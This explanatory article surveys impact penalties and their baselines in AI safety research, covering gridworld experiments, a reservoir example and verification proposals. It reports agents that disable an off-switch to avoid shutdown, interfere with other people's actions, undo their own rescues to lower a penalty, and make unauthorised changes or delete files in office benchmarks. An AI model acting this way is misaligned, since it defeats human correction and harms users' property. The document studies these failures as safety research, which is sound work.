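# Choosing the no-action baseline for impact penalties when the world model is incomplete

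## What is a deviation penalty, and why does it need a baseline?

A deviation penalty lowers an AI system's reward when the system changes the world. The penalty grows with the difference between the state the system has brought about and a reference state, called the baseline. In most versions, the baseline is an estimate of how things would have gone had the system done nothing. Researchers also call the penalty an impact penalty or impact regulariser. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The penalty is meant to curb side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal because its reward doesn't account for that damage.

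*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the usual example of this problem. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm. Harms left off the list don't reduce the reward, so an agent that optimises the reward will cause them for even a tiny gain on the task.

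*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds an omelette example to the vase example. An agent that has to get from A to B can walk around a vase and lose a little time, but an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible change would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette, however large the reward. The designer needs a rule that discourages breaking the vase and tolerates breaking the eggs, without having to mention either.

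Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward a designer really wants into a task part and an environment part. Designers are fairly good at specifying the task part, since the task is the reason they are building the system. The environment part is harder to write because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. A deviation penalty is a rough substitute for it, justified by the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse. This argument is about the average change, and it is weak where the existing state of affairs is bad.

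The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Such changes occurred in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, and a test that checked only for success would have missed them. Ambiguous instructions made the problem worse, but the models still fell for unambiguous traps 8.4% of the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gathered 207 reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, and 42% of them involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In one case, an agent installing a server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with all the access tokens in it. These reports cannot be used to estimate how common such accidents are. The office benchmark does measure this for its own tasks, but it relies on an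 explicit boundary of what the user authorised, and a deviation penalty is for cases where nobody has specified one.

### The penalised reward

The usual formula subtracts the penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state, and bₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same time step. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the scale λ sets how large a penalty that number produces. Krakovna and colleagues stress that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and Lindner and colleagues treat the scale as a third choice with its own problems.

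The scale λ determines whether the agent spares the vase but still breaks the eggs. Suppose walking around the vase means giving up 1 point of task reward, making the omelette earns 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as one unit of deviation. With λ at 10, the agent takes the detour, because losing 1 point is better than losing 10, and breaks the eggs, because the 50-point reward exceeds the penalty. It does the same for any λ between 1 and 50. Below 1 it breaks the vase, and above 50 it doesn't make the omelette. In a real deployment the designer does not know these two thresholds, which is one reason people still work on this part of the formula. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, to get a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

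The deviation measure can be as simple as a distance in centimetres, but whether that is sensible depends on how the designer represents the state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a spinning fan can be represented as either constant or perpetually changing, depending on the variables chosen. Another candidate is the difficulty of getting back from the current state to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues showed that under this measure the first irreversible act already incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Their own measure, relative reachability, averages over all possible states how much harder each is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation, the method that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on, measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of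 auxiliary goals differs from the baseline.

All of these measures need a baseline state for comparison. The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, which is the state of the world when the agent was deployed. This baseline stays fixed and has the great advantage that it can be recorded. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, and penalizing all change since deployment gives the agent a reason to resist natural processes and other people's actions. Two alternatives try to exclude those changes. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since deployment. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. Both rely on a no-op, an action that represents doing nothing for one time step. Each also creates its own incentives.

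Neither of those two states occurs unless the agent does nothing, so someone has to compute them. For this reason, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, count the prediction model as a separate ingredient, alongside the default world and the measure of impact. The model was easy to supply in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments because the environments were gridworlds, small boards of squares whose rules fix exactly what happens when the agent stands still. A model of a hospital or a river omits most of the details that affect what happens there.

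*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that other fields use a no-action state as a standard of performance, while work on side effects uses it only as the point from which to measure impact. In work on side effects, then, the baseline is not a target, and the no-action world may be a poor one. A deviation of zero means that the agent made no difference, good or bad.

### A limit inside a safety proof

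The comparison with doing nothing also appears in a line of research that relies on proof rather than on reward, as reinforcement learning does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof, or at least a bound on the probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over next states. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and the system passes if the verifier shows that this number is in a permitted range.

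The verifier's results hold only relative to the model. Under the definition, the model should therefore cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of overstating them where feasible. The model need not be complete. For example, a model of an aircraft's flight can omit the passengers' luggage tags. A broader specification requires the model to cover more.

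Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded this approach since 2024. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed modelling the "task-relevant aspects" of the world. Its sample specification set an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. The programme has since dropped its plan to fine-tune models, moved £18 million into tools for formal verification and turned to cybersecurity as its first application. The second version of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) still gives the example of a bound on harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual".

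Those specifications name a harm. Because the condition on the world model is so hard to meet, one might also want a clause that names no harm and caps the deviation from the no-action world. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that models are inevitably incomplete, whether written by hand or learned from data. Their example is a self-driving car whose designers tested it for yielding to pedestrians but never considered puddles, so it drives through them at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* describes a related gap. When engineers wrote a planning model and its goal together, the two matched, but someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know which variables it represents and so may leave some out.

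A general cap on deviation closes the second gap because it applies to every modelled variable, including those nobody thought to mention. It protects variables missing from the model only indirectly, on the assumption that an action with large effects on them will usually disturb some modelled ones too. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since an action could leave every modelled variable unchanged and still ruin something else. Attainable utility preservation relies on a similar assumption, that an action which greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve many auxiliary goals probably matters for the true one.

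A clause of this kind appears in a comment on Dalrymple's earlier proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The commenter sketches a theorem one might want to prove about a policy, which states that it very probably puts two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate "and has no other high-level effect". The last phrase is a deviation limit with a threshold near zero. It is very demanding, because nearly everything is relevant to a specification that forbids all other effects, so the model has to cover nearly everything. A cap also has no λ to trade deviation against the task, so whoever sets the threshold must allow for the effects the task requires, such as using up the eggs to make the omelette.

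The verifier needs a no-action world for comparison, and the incomplete model has to supply that world too. The cap therefore depends on the same model whose gaps were the reason for adding it.

### Errors in the comparison

To follow what goes wrong, split the true state of the world into two parts. The modelled variables are x, and the omitted ones are u. In reality each part affects the other:

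xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, aₜ)  
uₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

A partial world model predicts x from x and the action alone:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f̂(x̂ₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a simulated quantity. The omitted variables u affect x, so the model's predictions of x drift from its true values. The agent's actions also change u, and comparing x with any baseline will not detect that change.

Such an omission can make the model wrong at every step, rather than occasionally. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model's chance of error is at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1% and ten steps, that is about 90%. But if u affects x at every step, ε is 1 and the guaranteed probability is zero, even though the daily error may be small and regular.

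The baseline error is the distance between the simulated baseline b̂ₜ and the true one bₜ. For a single variable it is the size of b̂ₜ − bₜ. Two more quantities connect that error to the penalty. Write nₜ for the value x would really have had if the agent had done nothing over the period in question, which is the whole deployment for the inaction baseline and the last step for the stepwise one. The change the agent caused is c = xₜ − nₜ. The deviation that the penalty registers is m = xₜ − b̂ₜ. Spurious impact is measured deviation that the agent did not cause, and missed impact is change that the agent caused and the penalty does not register. For one modelled variable they come to this:

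| | Spurious impact | Missed impact |
|---|---|---|
| m and c point the same way, or one of them is zero | the excess of m over c in size, if any | the excess of c over m in size, if any |
| m and c point opposite ways | the full size of m | the full size of c |

The second row matters because a penalty usually counts only the size of a deviation, not its direction. Suppose a heating controller has warmed a room from 20 degrees to 23, and a faulty simulation predicts that the room would have been at 26 if the controller had taken no action. The penalty registers a deviation of 3 degrees, which matches the size of the controller's actual effect only by coincidence. Compared with the simulated 26 degrees, the controller appears to have cooled the room by 3 degrees, when it actually warmed it by 3.

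By these definitions, spurious and missed impact on a modelled variable always add up to the gap between b̂ₜ and nₜ, which is 6 degrees in the heated room. For both inaction baselines, that gap is the baseline error, so all of the error shows up as spurious or missed impact. The starting-state baseline has zero baseline error if the first day is recorded accurately, but it still produces spurious impact whenever the world changes on its own, because the first day's state is not what the present state would be without the agent's actions. Any changes the agent makes to u are additional and count entirely as missed impact, however accurate the baseline for x is.

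### The reservoir

Ammann lists water operations as a possible application, so this invented example uses a reservoir. An AI controls the releases from a reservoir whose level starts at 500 cm. It releases r centimetres of water a day during a 10-day trial. The world model contains only the level and the releases. In the model, the level falls by r each day and does not otherwise change. The model's builders left out a tributary that adds 2 cm a day.

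In the notation above, x is the reservoir's level, and u includes the tributary, the river below the dam and everything that lives in that river. For now, doing nothing means releasing no water. The true level after t days is 500 + (2 − r)t cm, so it is 520 − 10r cm when the trial ends on the tenth day. If the AI had kept the gates shut throughout, the level that day would have been 520 cm.

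## How do the three baselines behave when the no-action world is known exactly?

Even if the AI's model included the tributary, so that it could compute the no-action level exactly, the choice of baseline would still decide which behaviour the penalty favours. If the AI releases 2 cm a day, this cancels the inflow and the level stays at its starting value of 500 cm. On the tenth day, that is 20 cm below where it would be if the gates had stayed shut throughout, and 2 cm below where it would be if they had stayed shut on that day alone.

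Let sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state at time t if the agent follows its policy for the first k steps and takes the no-op at every later step. The actual state is sₜ⁽ᵗ⁾, or sₜ for short. The three baselines are different choices of bₜ in the penalty formula. The formula subtracts a penalty at every step, so the last two columns below show the sum of the reservoir's deviations over all ten days.

| Baseline | bₜ | Policy that generates it | Total if the AI releases 2 cm a day | Total if the gates stay shut |
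|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | none (a record of the first day) | 0 cm | 110 cm |
| Inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | the no-op at every step | 110 cm | 0 cm |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | the agent's own policy for t − 1 steps, then one no-op | 20 cm | 0 cm |

An AI that never touches the gates accumulates 110 cm of deviation from the starting state, all of it caused by the tributary. It can reduce this to zero by releasing the new water, so the starting-state baseline gives it an incentive to do so. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, but it counts the first day's release ten times, once for each day the level stays lower because of it. The stepwise baseline counts each release once.

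Lindner and colleagues trace the inaction baseline to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They read each baseline as an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. A designer who uses the starting state as the baseline assumes that things are already as they should be. With the inaction baseline, the designer assumes that processes already under way will make them so. The stepwise baseline adds the assumption that these processes, which include other people, keep adjusting to whatever the agent does.

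### From a difference to a number

Centimetres suit a reservoir, but most of the published experiments use measures based on what the agent could still do. The building block is reachability:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at exactly 1 the distance no longer matters, and R is the best available probability of ever getting there. Krakovna and colleagues compared three measures:

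- Unreachability: d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)
- Relative reachability: d(s; b) = the average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)
- Attainable utility: d(s; b) = the average over a set of auxiliary goals i of |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if goal i were its only goal. Naiff and Goel group relative reachability and attainable utility together because both sum differences in some kind of value between the two states. In its standard form, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains, but a designer can use either rule with either measure.

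A room with two vases shows how the measures differ. The agent can break either vase but repair neither, so the room has four possible states. With γ at 1, an agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach two of them, the state with both vases intact and the state with only the other vase broken. Its relative reachability penalty, compared with leaving both vases alone, is therefore 1/2. If it breaks both, the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

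### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on small gridworlds. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every pair of state and action and corrects it by trial and error. The agent trained on each gridworld for 10,000 episodes, exploring gradually less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The agent estimated reachability from the moves it had seen, but a perfect model of the environment supplied the outcome of every no-op, so it did not have to estimate the baselines.

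The researchers graded each agent with a performance function that the agent never saw, which gave 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour. They also used it to tune the penalty, trying eight values of the scale λ from 0.1 to 300 for each combination and keeping the best. A real designer has no such function to tune against. The failures are therefore more informative than the passes, since a combination failed only if none of the eight values worked.

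#### Sushi

The Sushi board is a restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish of sushi moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a diner at the end of the belt eats the dish if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can walk there without touching the belt, or step into the dish's square on the way, which takes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

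The starting-state baseline compares the current state with the initial board, where the dish is uneaten. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and relative reachability penalises it for that. The agent can avoid much of this penalty by taking the diner's food away. It did so under both relative reachability and attainable utility, and scored 0. Without a penalty, the agent did better, scoring 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. Researchers call it interference when an agent lowers its penalty by preventing a change that would have happened anyway.

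Both inaction baselines remove the agent's incentive to stop the diner from eating the sushi. The diner eats it in the comparison world too, so the meal adds nothing to the deviation. Every measure reached near-optimal performance with either baseline.

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also passed the Sushi test, but this doesn't count in its favour. The agent can never return the board to its opening arrangement, so R(s; s₀) is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum of 1 on every step of both routes. A fixed penalty per step only penalises time, so it cannot affect a choice between two routes of equal length. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a blog post that summarises these experiments, says the measure passes "arguably, for the wrong reason". The same measure would be useless here as a limit in a safety specification, because every policy, including doing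 nothing, would exceed the limit.

#### Vase

The Vase board also has a conveyor belt, this time carrying a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. The desired behaviour is to rescue the vase and then stay put.

The inaction baseline compares the agent's world with one in which nobody rescued the vase, so the vase in the comparison world is broken for the rest of the episode. After the rescue, the agent's world has an intact vase, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every remaining step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step and the agent finishes the rescue with 17 steps to go. If it leaves the vase safe, it loses 17 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it loses a few points before the vase breaks and none afterwards. It keeps its 50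 points either way, so it puts the vase back. This is called offsetting, which means the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier action to lower the penalty. In the experiments, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both produced offsetting and scored 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98.

The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue once, at the step when the agent earns the reward. After that, the vase is off the belt in the comparison world too, so putting it back would count as a new change. All the penalties with this baseline did well.

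Some measures avoid offsetting even with the inaction baseline. If relative reachability is undiscounted and counts only losses, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty, because the agent could still put it back and let it break, so it can still reach everything the baseline offers. With discounting, getting back to a broken vase takes several steps, and that small delay creates a penalty. Counting gains also creates a penalty, because an intact vase opens new possibilities. Attainable utility that counted only losses gave mixed results, which the researchers attributed to convergence problems.

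Another remedy is to change the task reward and leave the penalty as it is. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. An agent that put the vase back would then lose the later rewards. This works as long as the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step. The designer has to specify only the task part of the reward, which is the easier part.

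Sushi and Vase are almost the same physical system. In both, an object moves towards the end of a belt, and the agent can step in. The designer wants the agent to save the vase but not the sushi, and no baseline contains that information. The starting-state baseline favours saving the object on both boards, which is wrong for the sushi. The inaction baseline favours letting the belt take the object on both, which is wrong for the vase once the agent has collected its reward.

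#### Box

The Box board has no belt, and nothing on it moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved later. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50.

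Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box even if it pushes the box back. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum on both routes, so the agent took the short one under every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalize pushing the box into the corner more heavily because it rules out many more states, and with both measures the agent took the longer route. The failure under unreachability came from the deviation measure, and no choice of baseline could fix it.

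#### All combinations

The next table brings the results from the three boards together.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | fails Box | fails Vase and Box | fails Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | fails Box | fails Box | fails Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |
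| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | fails Sushi | passes all | passes all |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, losses only | fails Sushi | mixed on Vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | fails Sushi | fails Vase | passes all |

The stepwise baseline performs best unless the measure is unreachability. Only one penalty passes every test with the inaction baseline, but it ignores any change the agent could reverse, however long the reversal would take.

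These boards were built to isolate incentives, and the agent gives up nothing by behaving badly. It needs no extra steps to take the sushi and loses no points for the moves it makes to put the vase back, so even a tiny penalty can tip its choice. The results show which way each baseline pushes an agent, but not how strongly it would push if behaving badly took extra steps or lost points.

### The attainable-utility ablation

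Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2019 with attainable utility as the measure. It was an ablation study, which changes one part of a working method at a time to see which parts matter. Most of their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions, and λ was 0.67.

They used five gridworlds. Options is the box-in-the-corner problem, and Offset is the vase on the belt. In Damage, the agent should avoid bumping into a person who paces across its path. In Interference, the agent should reach its goal without blocking a pallet that is sliding towards a person. In Correction, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, and it should leave the switch alone even though it then never reaches the goal.

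The complete method, with the stepwise baseline and a measure that counts both losses and gains, passed all five tests. With the starting-state baseline, the agent went out of its way to stop the pallet and also disabled the off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it failed only Offset, where it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline and a measure that counts only losses, it failed only Correction. An agent that escapes shutdown can pursue more goals than one that is switched off, so a measure that ignores gains does not register the escape.

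The study also tested relative reachability with the inaction baseline, counting only losses, and it failed Offset and Correction. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five boards with their stepwise baseline and with gains counted too, but they did not run that version. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the ablation without the relative reachability row and states the prediction without qualification. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support the prediction for interference and offsetting. They could not test it on the off-switch board because their code for the stepwise baseline assumed a deterministic world, and that board is not deterministic.

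One agent in the ablation had no world model. It learned from experience how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after a given action and after a no-op, and its penalty was the difference between the two. It passed every board except Correction, where an action's consequences arrive too late for a one-step comparison to capture them. The agent didn't need a simulated baseline state, but it had to try the no-op often enough to learn what followed.

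The two groups wrote their code separately, and *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that their results were similar, with one exception. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, whereas in the ablation the starting-state agent disabled it. This difference may come from the choice of λ, since Turner and colleagues report that their agent left the switch alone once λ was above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ separately for each board, up to 300. The agreement on interference and offsetting is good evidence that these failures come from the baselines and not from a bug in one program. It is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be, because both groups followed the same proposal for an ablation study and used the same kind of board.

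### A definition of interference, and a proof

Researchers had identified interference case by case until Krakovna and colleagues defined it in a 2020 paper. The paper replaces the penalty with an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task i consists of reaching one goal state and comes up with probability F(i). Its value from state s is γ raised to the power Nᵢ(s), the number of steps from s to the goal. This reward gives the agent a reason to keep future tasks achievable, and therefore to stop other people from making them impossible.

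To test for interference, set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives nothing except the auxiliary reward. Let W(π) be the total discounted reward it expects to collect from the starting state under policy π. Let π′ be the baseline policy, for instance taking the no-op at every step. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

W(π) > W(π′)

An agent in this position has no job to do, and it could still gain by doing something other than nothing.

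The paper's smallest example has two states, which can be read as a restaurant with an uneaten dish (x₀) and the same restaurant after the meal (x₁). If the agent does nothing, the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and stays there. The agent can instead keep the world in x₀, but it cannot return there from x₁. Keeping the world in x₀ is worth more to the agent whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ at 0.9, this holds whenever a future task that needs the dish is more than a tenth as likely as one that needs the meal to be over.

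The remedy is a reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the start. After t steps the real agent is in state sₜ and the reference agent is in s′ₜ, which is the inaction baseline if π′ is the no-op policy. Both then set out for the goal of task i, and the reward arrives only when the slower of the two gets there. In a deterministic world the value of the task is therefore

γ^max(Nᵢ(sₜ), Nᵢ(s′ₜ))

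The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if doing nothing would have made it impossible.

The proof that this removes the interference incentive takes only a few lines. The larger of two step counts is at least Nᵢ(s′ₜ), and γ is less than 1, so

γ^max(Nᵢ(sₜ), Nᵢ(s′ₜ)) ≤ γ^Nᵢ(s′ₜ)

The agent's actions cannot change the right-hand side. An agent that follows the baseline policy is in state s′ₜ, so the two sides are equal. Summing over all tasks and time steps gives W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every policy π, so no policy does better than the baseline when there is no task.

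The result carries over to relative reachability with the inaction baseline. If n and n′ are the two step counts, the value of a task is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, which equals γⁿ′ − max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0). When all goals are equally likely, the average of the subtracted part equals the relative reachability penalty. The remaining part, γⁿ′, depends only on the baseline. The two methods therefore give the agent the same incentives in a deterministic world, as Naiff and Goel note in their review.

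The same inequality also explains offsetting. Once the agent has rescued the vase and collected its 50 points, no task reward remains for the rest of the episode, so the agent does best in the baseline state, where the vase is broken. The property that stops the agent from taking the sushi therefore also gives it a reason to return the vase to the belt.

The proof requires three conditions. First, the world must be deterministic, because otherwise random events could differ between the agent and its reference copy. Second, the agent must not be able to control the reference trajectory. The stepwise baseline violates this condition. If the agent has taken the dish off the belt, the comparison world also contains an uneaten dish, which raises the future-task reward. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoids this problem because its penalty lacks the term γⁿ′. Third, s′ₜ must be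 the state that doing nothing would really lead to. If a faulty model supplies some other state, an agent that does nothing no longer matches its own baseline, and the two sides of the inequality need not be equal for that agent.

The accompanying experiments relaxed that last condition slightly. The agent had no perfect model of the no-op, so it used the outcomes it had seen and assumed that the world would stay unchanged wherever it had not yet tried doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues report that this gave similar results to an exact baseline. On a version of the Sushi board where taking the dish meant a longer walk, the agent without a baseline took the dish in every episode and the agent with one never did. When a small neural network estimated the values of future tasks, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. This is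 encouraging, but the boards were tiny and followed fixed rules, and the agent had tens of thousands of episodes to fill the gaps in its model. The model was incomplete only temporarily, and it left out no relevant variable.

### Larger worlds and later use

The starting-state baseline also caused interference in a less predictable environment with far more states than the sushi bar. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent has to create or remove patterns, and some levels contain spawners that produce new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley penalized their agents for every cell that differed from its starting state, partly because this baseline needs no simulation. On levels with spawners, an agent trained this way tended to destroy the spawners rather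 than let them make new patterns. The penalty also increased the agent's damage to the randomly changing patterns.

Wainwright and Eckersley graded the agents against an inaction baseline. They computed it by running a copy of each level without the agent and sampling many of the states that followed, which is easy to do in a game. They did not recommend this baseline for training, and they called the search for a good training baseline "very much an unsolved problem".

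*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility in the same game, using a neural network to learn the value of acting and of doing nothing. On two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, the agent with the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than the attainable-utility agent, though it earned less reward. On the task with spawners, the starting-state agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, while the attainable-utility agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward. This contrast fits the gridworld results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the starting-state penalty also used a different deviation measure, counting changed cells instead of comparing attainable rewards.

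Later researchers have mostly adopted the gridworld conclusions without retesting them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for the reasons given in 2018 and 2019, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* bases its account of no-action baselines on papers published between 2017 and 2020. No independent group appears to have rerun the full set of baselines and measures, even where the no-action world is known exactly.

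## Which delayed harms does the stepwise baseline miss?

The stepwise baseline registers each release from the reservoir in full because the water level drops the same day. Many effects take longer to appear. Suppose an agent drops a vase from the top of a tall building, and the deviation measure counts broken objects. One step later, the vase is falling in the real world and still in the agent's hand in the comparison world, but it is intact in both. At the next step, the comparison world starts from the falling vase, so the vase keeps falling there even if the agent does nothing. It eventually breaks in both worlds, so the penalty stays at zero even though the agent destroyed the vase.

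*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) uses this example to explain the usual fix and then shows where it fails. Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper.

### Inaction rollouts

The repair compares two futures instead of two present states. An inaction rollout is a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. One rollout starts from the current state and the other from the stepwise baseline. In the notation introduced for the baselines, the comparison is between

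sₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ and sₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The two sequences differ only in the agent's last action. Just after the agent lets go of the vase, the vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the agent is penalized immediately for the breakage.

Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues use all the steps. For each source of value V, such as the reachability of one particular state, they take a weighted average along the rollout:

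rollout value = (1 − γ) · [V(k = 0) + γ·V(k = 1) + γ²·V(k = 2) + …]

The penalty then compares the rollout values of the two starting points. If breaking the vase lowers V by 1, a vase that breaks k steps later adds γᵏ to the deviation. With γ at 0.99, this is 0.97 after three steps and 0.37 after a hundred, so the penalty is smaller for slower harms.

Relative reachability and attainable utility can detect some delayed effects even without a rollout. If nobody can catch the falling vase, states with an intact vase become unreachable as soon as the agent lets go. But both measures are calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, so they miss harm that the agent could still prevent and won't.

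The off-switch board shows how large this gap can be. Take an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is still running. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal is worth 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing now, the goal is still worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could disable the switch one step later. The difference is 1. With the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the full value of staying on is 250, so the one-step comparison captures only 1/250 of it. In a rollout, the agent keeps doing nothing after the first step, so the comparison world ends in shutdown.

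### The door and the red light

Rollouts make the agent pay in advance for a harm it sets up. They don't give it a reason to avert that harm afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues show this in their 2020 paper with an agent that has to go to a shop:

- The agent starts at home. To leave, it must open the front door, which brings it outside with the door open and a vase in the house still intact.
- If it does nothing there, the wind blows in and knocks the vase over. The agent can then walk to the shop, with the vase broken.
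- If it closes the door instead, the vase survives, and the agent can walk to the shop with the vase intact.

In this example, a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation, and the door and the agent's own position don't count. Opening the door incurs a penalty of 1, because the vase breaks in the rollout from the agent's new state but not in the rollout from the stepwise baseline, where the agent stayed indoors. Once the agent is outside, leaving the door open adds no further penalty, because the vase also breaks in the new baseline, where the agent does nothing. If the agent closes the door, it saves a vase that would have broken by default. A measure that counts only losses ignores this, so the total penalty stays at 1. A measure that also counts gains adds another 1, which brings the total to 2.

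The penalty for closing the door is therefore never lower than the penalty for leaving it open, and closing it takes the agent a step. Raising λ doesn't help, because it increases the penalty for opening the door whatever the agent does next. A higher λ can keep the agent at home but cannot make it close the door. Counting gains in the penalty makes the problem worse here, even though it stopped Turner and colleagues' agent from disabling its off-switch.

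The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. It compares the outcome with a house where the door is shut and the vase is intact, so the agent is penalized for a broken vase if it leaves the door open, but not if it closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline for this reason. None of their gridworlds contains a door, so only this argument supports the recommendation.

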